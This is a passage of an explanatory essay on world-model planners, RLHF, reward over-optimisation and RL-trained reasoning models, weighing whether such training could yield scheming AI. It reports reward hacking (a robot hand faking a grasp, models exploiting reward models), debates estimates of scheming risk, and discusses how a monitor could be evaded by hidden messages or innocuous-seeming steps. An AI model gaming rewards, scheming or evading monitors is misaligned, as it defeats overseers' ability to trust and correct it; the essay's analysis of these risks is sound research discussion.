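Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set a harder version of the task. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to use the mouse and keyboard as people do and could not practise in the real game at all. This resembles robotics, where letting a half-trained machine learn by trial and error is slow and can be dangerous. Its only data were 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid human players. It has two billion parameters, ten times as many as DreamerV3's standard model, and its training has three phases:

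1. The world model learns to predict video. Given the previous frames and the player's actions, it generates the next frame.
2. The same network learns to predict what the human players did and which rewards they earned, given a task such as "mine iron". This produces an imitation policy and a reward model.
3. The policy practises inside the world model. The reward model scores the imagined play, and RL adjusts the policy, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy.

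In the third phase, Dreamer 4 makes an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse, regardless of the size of the difference.

To check the world model, the researchers had a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model. However, the model could use only the previous 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes changed for no reason.

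The finished agent then played 1,000 hour-long games in the real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent built from Gemma 3, a pretrained model for text and images, to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 did better after practising inside the world model than it did from imitation alone, with the largest gains on the harder items. But the researchers gave it the intermediate tasks in order, so it didn't have to work out the route to a diamond.

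As with DreamerV3, the policy that plays the game responds without looking ahead. Its success supports using world models for training but isn't direct evidence about planning at run time.

### V-JEPA 2: planning a robot's movements

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a better test of direct optimisation. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict a compressed description of what was missing, instead of the exact pixels. This lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every blade of grass. They then trained a second network, on less than 62 hours of robot video, to predict how this description changes when a robot arm moves. The combined system is called V-JEPA 2-AC.

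To use it, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a gripper holding a cup. The system then solves

a* = argmin over a of ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖

where z describes the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, P predicts the description after action a, and z_goal describes the picture. The search draws 800 possible movements at random, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and draws new ones around them. After ten rounds the robot makes the chosen movement, of at most about 13 centimetres, and the process starts again.

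The researchers ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate human-controlled robots. Each figure below is an average across the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (plans) | Octo (imitates) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
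| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner did as well or better on every task. The two systems also differ in their networks and training data, so we can't credit the whole gap to planning. In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues ran a similar search with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. It may have failed partly because it tried a tenth as many movements in each round, but a planner depends heavily on a fast, accurate model.

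V-JEPA 2-AC meets Turner's condition that most of the optimisation come from the search more clearly than AlphaZero does, because it cannot choose a movement without the search. Turner also requires the agent to be effective, and V-JEPA 2-AC was only modestly so. It looked only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it two extra pictures of intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The researchers write that longer plans would suffer from accumulating errors and an exponentially growing number of options, a problem they leave to future work. To speed up planning, they suggest training a policy inside the world model and starting the search from the policy's proposals, which would make the system a hybrid like the ones Millidge expected.

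### LeCun's architecture and the Era of Experience

V-JEPA 2 comes from a larger plan by Yann LeCun, one of its authors and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an AI that would normally act by planning to minimise a built-in cost. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores the predictions, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. The designers fix one part of the cost, which works like pain or hunger. The other part is a trainable critic that estimates future cost, so the planner doesn't have to look all the way ahead. For familiar tasks, the system could train a quick policy to copy the planner's choices.

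This is very close to what Millidge had in mind, and V-JEPA 2-AC tests only part of it. It has the world model and the search, but its cost is just the distance to an image that someone chose. It has no fixed drives and no critic, so we can't infer from the robot results how a machine with permanent built-in costs would behave.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, set out a related programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI which learns from human data will run short of useful material and struggle to go beyond what people already know. They propose that future agents learn mainly from their own long-running interaction with the world. Rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness goal or exam scores for learning a language, and the user's feedback would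 adjust which measurements count. They expect such agents to plan with world models, but their programme would also allow a policy that learns from experience and never plans.

LeCun and Silver have since founded companies to pursue these ideas, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence respectively. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that neither plan explains how to choose a cost or reward that would keep a powerful agent safe.

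### Comparison with pretrained generative models

All these systems are small compared with large language models. OpenAI Five's network had 159 million parameters, and Dreamer 4 has two billion. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, and its training took nearly five times as much computation as OpenAI Five's.

The difference in generality is larger still. OpenAI Five could play only one game, and DreamerV3 used the same settings for many tasks but trained a new agent for each. A single language model can translate, write code and answer questions about subjects it had no separate training in. Turner therefore had good reason in 2024 to doubt that direct optimisation had worked at scale outside board games, and the robot experiments of 2025 are too limited to remove that doubt.

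The newest world models are pretrained on a huge amount of existing data, the method that made language models general. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes V-JEPA 2 as a video model pretrained this way, which developers can turn into a robot planner with a little extra training. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 the players' actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions almost as well as it did with the actions for every hour, so most of its learning came from the video alone.

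This weakens the contrast Millidge drew between direct optimisers and scaled-up generative models. A planner needs a good model of the world, and pretraining on video is becoming the usual way to get one. If developers scale up these models successfully, they will also remove one of the main obstacles to planning outside board games, even if they never intend to build an agent.

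## Language models tuned on human preferences

When Turner wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* in 2024, he was mostly thinking of large pretrained language models with a little RL added at the end. Pretraining alone doesn't make a model follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. By 2024, RLHF was the usual way to fix this. Turner wrote that GPT-4 as we know it would not exist without RLHF, and he used this to argue against Bostrom, who had thought RL looked unpromising.

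### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and the training had three steps:

1. Imitation: contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
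2. Reward model: for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A second network learned to give each answer a number that predicted these rankings.
3. RL: the model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

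P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The third step then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model as it was before RL. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the new policy's answers, in units called nats. If the old model chose between two answers equally often and the new one picks the first 90% of the time, the KL is about 0.37 nats.

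The constant β sets the price of moving away. In theory, the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

so it takes the old probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Suppose that two answers were equally likely before RL, and that one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the better answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

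The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, mostly from the model before RL. The reward model may therefore give a high score to a strange answer that no contractor would like. Without the penalty, training could move the policy towards such answers.

Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course that the reward model plays the role that the environment plays in ordinary RL, and that it scores a whole response at once. Each episode in InstructGPT's training was one prompt and one response, whereas a Dota match has 20,000 steps, so the training gave the model little practice at pursuing an outcome in a changing world.

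### What InstructGPT achieved

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some well-chosen examples.

These comparisons measured how well the answers met customers' requests, most of which involved writing or brainstorming, so they don't show that the small model had more knowledge than the large one. Some of the improvement came from the imitation step, before any RL, but adding RL improved the answers further. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, even though its tuning data contained very little of either.

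Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A small amount of RL had greatly changed a general-purpose model's behaviour, while most of the model's knowledge and ability came from pretraining.

InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They had told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

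### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without RL, by drawing n answers from the original model and returning the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n sampling, is the direct-optimisation counterpart of RLHF. It leaves the network unchanged and searches again for every prompt, which takes about n times as much compute as generating one answer.

We can calculate how far this moves the answers from the original model. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that a particular answer beats. To win, it has to beat the other n − 1 draws, so its probability changes by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

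KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

with equality if no answers tie. For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Even 60,000 answers give only about 10 nats.

Millidge warned that a direct optimiser with enough computing power could depart without limit from its earlier behaviour. Best-of-n is a direct optimiser, but it can only return answers that the original model might have written, and finding very unlikely ones takes an enormous number of draws. RL, the amortised method here, can more easily move away from the original behaviour because it repeatedly changes the model and draws new answers from the changed version. A search that built up its answers step by step, as AlphaZero builds its tree, would be less limited than best-of-n.

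Developers can also train the model on the winning answers, a method Lambert calls rejection sampling. The model then learns to produce in one attempt what previously took a search, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own search.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and optimising against it too hard makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth.

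The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using RL or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score as the KL increased. With d for the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
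- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own fitted constants α and β (this β is not the penalty in the RLHF objective). At small distances the α term dominates and quality rises, but as the distance grows the β term outweighs it and quality falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

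For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve has slope 1 − 0.4d, which reaches zero at d = 2.5. At that point the KL is 6.25 nats and n is roughly 1,400.

| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

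With these numbers, drawing a million answers is barely better than drawing 16.

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, true quality rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues think the decline is mostly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

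Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem. The KL penalty made training settle closer to the original model, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it, so adding the penalty was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The researchers also compared RL with best-of-n. RL needed far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' results were much more alike, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. This is some evidence against treating direct optimisation as more dangerous in itself. Both methods optimised the same flawed reward, and here the flaw mattered more than whether the optimisation happened in training or at run time.

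The experiment leaves out some ways RLHF can fail. The gold model is a neural network, so it may share mistakes with the proxies, and even a model that predicted human ratings perfectly could reward behaviour people do not want. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback got good ratings by appearing to grasp a ball without doing so. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

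Over-optimisation doesn't imply that a model wants a high score. Turner discusses an OpenAI program that learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game. Training had directly reinforced the circling, so we needn't suppose the program cared about its reward. A language model that learns to write long answers because a reward model scores them highly is a similar case. Turner contrasts the boat program with a future system that decides to increase its own reward even though training never reinforced doing so.

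### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. They modelled the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The largest possible gain is then roughly

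σ × √(2 × min(K, log m))

where K is the allowed KL and m is the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. A developer should therefore set K near log m, which is about 7 nats for a thousand relevant comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Because of the logarithm, a developer would need about a trillion relevant comparisons to double the gain available from a thousand. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results closely, including those for best-of-n. If the same relationship holds for human feedback, developers can't expect to remove the limits of RLHF just by paying for more ratings.

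### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is amortised optimisation despite its name. DPO reverses the formula for the ideal policy given above, so an answer counts as having high reward if tuning has made it more likely than it was in the original model. It then adjusts the language model until these implied rewards predict people's choices.

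Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, by training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, which GPT-4 judged. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, measured by KL divergence. When the researchers allowed a large divergence, the models often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The decline was smaller with IPO and with larger models.

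Gao and colleagues' curve for RL also fitted these results well. Over-optimisation can therefore happen whenever training pushes a model hard towards a limited sample of human preferences, even without a separate reward model.

### What "light RLHF" meant

Turner called it "not plausible" that bigger networks, pretraining and "light RLHF" would produce a schemer. One participant took "light" to mean that the training teaches the model nothing qualitatively new, and said that one round of DPO on fewer than 100,000 examples would surely count. InstructGPT probably fits this definition too.

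This participant agreed that such training probably wouldn't produce a schemer, but put the chance closer to 5% than to 0.1%. Another commenter who had praised the essay gave the same estimate. Nobody in this exchange defended 0.1%, and we can't tell from Turner's phrase "not plausible" which figure he would have chosen. The difference matters because a 5% chance of building a system that works against its developers would justify expensive precautions.

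Turner was confident partly because he rejected the "counting argument", which holds that training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest system. A schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals. Turner, drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied that by similar reasoning neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else, since far more functions do that than generalise correctly, yet networks often generalise well. A critic in the thread answered that researchers had spent decades selecting methods that generalise, and that this doesn't show whether good behaviour will carry over to much more capable systems. Both points have merit, since counting possible functions is weak evidence for scheming and the failure of that argument is weak evidence of safety.

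The participant who defined "light" cared about it because, if RLHF teaches a model nothing new, developers can train another copy of the pretrained model to monitor the tuned one, and the monitor will be just as competent. It could check every action and send the most suspicious ones to people for review. Another participant objected that hiding a scheme may be easier than detecting one, and that many harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful plan. The first replied that the monitor would see everything the tuned model saw, and that a model that had learned to hide messages in its text would have learned something new, so its training would no longer be light. The proposal therefore becomes less reassuring as RL adds more abilities.

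As of 2026, developers still tune their most capable models on human preferences, but they have added much larger RL stages on problems whose answers a program can check, to improve reasoning and coding. "Light RLHF" no longer describes this training. In 2024, one of the commenters who had given the 5% estimate accepted that any risk of scheming would grow with more and stronger RL. That estimate was for lighter training, so we can't apply it to current models.

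## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers

With enough RLHF training, a model starts to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Developers can avoid this problem on tasks where a simple program can check the result, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks that come with tests. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however convincing it sounds. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

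Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has changed the evidence on direct reward optimisation more than any other development since Millidge and Turner's exchange. OpenAI launched o1, the first prominent model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, but published little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability, DeepSeek-R1, and described its training in detail.

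### R1-Zero: learning to reason from right and wrong answers

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) describes two models, of which R1-Zero is the more informative. The developers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual step of training it to imitate worked answers. They told it to write out its reasoning and then its answer. They did not score the reasoning itself, since half of the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the other half on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers.

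In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. Human competitors average about 38%.

The answers also became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and became common after about step 8,000. The researchers say the model developed this behaviour by itself, but at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer, and accuracy and length both jumped. The higher limit may have caused some of the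 late change.

R1-Zero learned without demonstrations during RL, but its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including reasoning worked out by people, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether the method depended on text from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated it with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen2-Math's developer had tuned to follow instructions. The method therefore works without o1's reasoning to copy, but it seems to need a capable starting model, because two other small models barely improved on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

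R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the developers trained R1 with both RL and imitation of readable examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as R1-Zero. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests answers to general requests, R1 scored 87.6%, up from R1-Zero's 24.7%.

No program can check whether an essay is good, so Guo and colleagues used a reward model for general requests. They used it only in the last 400 steps of training, because the language model learned to exploit it when they used it for longer. In one run, the reward model's scores kept rising while results on programming problems fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had measured in 2022.

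### Group-relative updates

DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a form of policy gradient. PPO needs a second large network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same question with each other. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

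and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that the model makes eight attempts, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

- If two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.
- If seven are right, each of them gets only +0.38, and the single wrong answer gets −2.65.
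- If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight succeed.

The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 0.16%. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because one side wins every game of Go, so even random play produces a signal. A language model that wrote random text would practically never solve a competition problem, so without pretraining, RL would have no successes to reinforce.

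The advantage also applies to the whole attempt. Training reinforces lucky guesses, and if the model makes a mistake but corrects it and gets the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

DeepSeek used only a very weak KL penalty, and every 400 steps it updated the reference model to the latest policy. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's movement without limiting how far it could move in total. This differs greatly from the "light RLHF" Turner had in mind.

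GRPO is model-free and amortised in the terms of Millidge's essay, because once the model is trained, no outside program searches through its possible answers. This does not settle whether a long chain of thought is itself a kind of planning.

### Why tree search did not scale for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried the method that had worked for AlphaZero. Its researchers split answers into smaller parts and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations, guided by a network that estimated the value of each partial answer. They then trained the language model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

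The supplement gives two reasons why this did not scale. One is the number of options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, a language model has 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three fragments, compared with about 43,000 for three moves in chess. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The other is that the value network was hard to train, and AlphaZero's method depends on that network continuing to improve.

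In discussing PPO, the researchers explain that a partial answer is difficult to judge because a model that reasons at length often corrects itself, so an early mistake is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right. A chess player who loses a queen, by contrast, can't take the move back. AlphaProof avoided much of this difficulty because Lean checks each step of a proof.

Tree search improved DeepSeek's answers at run time when it used an already trained value network. DeepSeek failed to get repeated improvement, in which search trains the network and the network improves the search, and added that others might still succeed. This is evidence for Turner's side, because a capable team tried both approaches on the same kind of problem and only the one without planning scaled. But it is one company's report of an early attempt, with few details, and it can't establish that tree search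 on language models will keep failing.

### Does RL add ability or sharpen what pretraining gave?

R1-Zero's scores show that RL makes correct answers much more common, but not whether the pretrained model could already produce them occasionally. This matters for both forecasting and safety. The 2024 thread's proposal to monitor a tuned model with a copy of the pretrained one works best if the model learns nothing new during tuning. Millidge's view that amortised systems stay close to their training data is also more reassuring if RL only selects among behaviours the pretrained model already has.

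Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that a model solves 2% of the time looks nearly hopeless in a single attempt, but the model will solve it at least once in 256 attempts 99.4% of the time. With two problems, A and B, we can see how RL might raise the usual score while reducing the number of problems a model can solve:

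| | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on several sets of maths problems, and ran similar comparisons for code and for problems with images. The RL versions did better when each model had one attempt or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before RL than after it. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could solve almost every problem that the RL version could.

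One objection is that a model given many attempts may reach correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the original model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the RL version for 23 of 25. The AIME check covered only a handful of problems, but the results on code support the same conclusion, and it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

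Pass@k can also rise when a model learns something new. The researchers tested a small model trained by distillation, which means imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, in this case R1. It solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts, an effect that RL did not have.

Their experiments used public models with fairly modest amounts of RL, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. They also suggested that models might learn more from tasks with many rounds of interaction, which expose them to situations not in their pretraining data.

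The pass@k results give some support to direct optimisation. Where a reliable checker exists at run time, as with unit tests or Lean, a developer can draw 256 answers from the original model and keep one that passes. This is best-of-n sampling with an almost perfect reward, and in these experiments it solved more problems with the original model than with the RL version. Most users can't check answers so easily, and few would pay for 256 attempts, so a model that usually gets the answer right the first time is more useful to them.

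### Reproducing the gain without training

If RL only makes the pretrained model's better answers more likely, sampling differently from the pretrained model should give similar results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this by "sharpening" the model's probabilities. It draws each complete answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability the model gives that answer and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely.

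This differs from the usual way of making a model more predictable, which is to lower its "temperature" so that it favours the most likely next fragment. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that low temperature sharpens each choice separately, while power sampling sharpens whole answers. Suppose a model begins with X 60% of the time and then chooses equally among six answers, so that each has a probability of 10%. The other 40% of the time it begins with Y, which leads to a single answer. Sharpening only the first choice with α = 4 makes the model begin with X about 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers with the same α makes it begin with Y about 98% of the time, because the answer that begins with Y is the most likely one.

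Computing these probabilities exactly would mean considering every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and deciding whether to keep each change. Their method uses no training or reward, but it matched, and sometimes beat, a leading RL method on single answers. It was slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

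Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, let the pretrained model write the answer and used the reasoning model to decide when to steer it towards a particular kind of reasoning step. Steering only about 5–12% of the text fragments recovered roughly 76% of the improvement from RL. It recovered much less of the improvement from distillation, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation teaches models new things.

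Harder problems show the limits of sharpening. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a model with four billion parameters by RL and tried several ways of getting the same improvement from the original. They used 120 AIME problems:

| Method | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Power sampling at selected points | 9.8% |
| Original model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
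| Original model, with about 4% of fragments chosen by the RL model | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

Power sampling had helped a little on an easier set of problems, but in these tests it gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The length limit on answers may be one reason, since sharpening made the model more likely to repeat itself or reach that limit. Forcing the model to start with "Alright", as the RL model always did, recovered about a third of the RL model's gain. Using the RL model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next fragments recovered 90%.

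RL changed only a small fraction of the model's choices, but those choices had a large effect. Each borrowed fragment affects everything the original model writes afterwards, and the answers became almost twice as long. The original model did not make these choices at the right points by itself. When Zhang and colleagues used the original model's own top choice of fragment at the same points, most of the additional benefit disappeared. The experiment fits both the view that RL taught the model very little and the view that it taught the model something important.

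### Evidence that RL can reach new problems

Other researchers think the pass@k results understate what RL can do. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a mix of reasoning tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that Liu's team reported solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

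*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them throughout RL. The model learned to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems. If a model loses more problems than it gains, its pass@256 falls even though it has learned to solve new ones. Training only on problems that the original model had failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the original's on difficult tests.

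This is a good objection to measuring what RL teaches by the total, but it doesn't quite show that the original model could not have solved the new problems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so the original model could probably already solve some of these problems on rare attempts, and RL made it solve them much more often.

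Researchers have also studied the networks' internals, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features (patterns of internal activity) that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The findings are compatible because they concern different parts of what a network does, but neither is broad enough to settle the dispute.

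*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the most helpful explanation, which is that small improvements multiply over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. It solves the problem about once in 44,000 attempts and has a 0.6% chance of solving it within 256. If RL raises its reliability to 95% per step, it solves the problem 21% of the time. RL can therefore bring a problem within practical reach by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

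On this account, RL may teach few new steps and still produce long sequences of steps that the pretrained model would almost never complete, so there is no single answer to whether RL adds ability or sharpens it. This weakens the case for using the pretrained model as a monitor. It might recognise each step but have more trouble following a plan that it could never carry out itself. The experiments mostly involved small models and maths problems, so we don't know how far this applies to the largest models working on long tasks.

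### How performance grows with RL compute

A method works at scale only if it keeps improving with more computing power. Khatri and colleagues measured this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. They trained models on maths problems and tested them on similar problems that they had kept out of training. The share of correct answers followed

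R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the amount of RL computation, R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

For example, let R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. The score is 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 8,000 and 58% after 32,000. The first 2,000 GPU-hours add 20 percentage points, while the last 24,000 add only about six.

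The researchers' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with eight billion parameters. The curve they fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it. A larger pretrained model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computation. RL therefore works better on a stronger pretrained model and doesn't replace pretraining.

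These ceilings may not be limits on RL in general, because each curve describes one model and one set of problems, and a developer can change both. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the plateau usually appears only very late in training. Before that, a formula without a ceiling, in which the score rises by the same amount with every doubling of computation, fits about as well as one with a ceiling, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. Both formulas predicted maths results reliably up to about twice the computation they were fitted to, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

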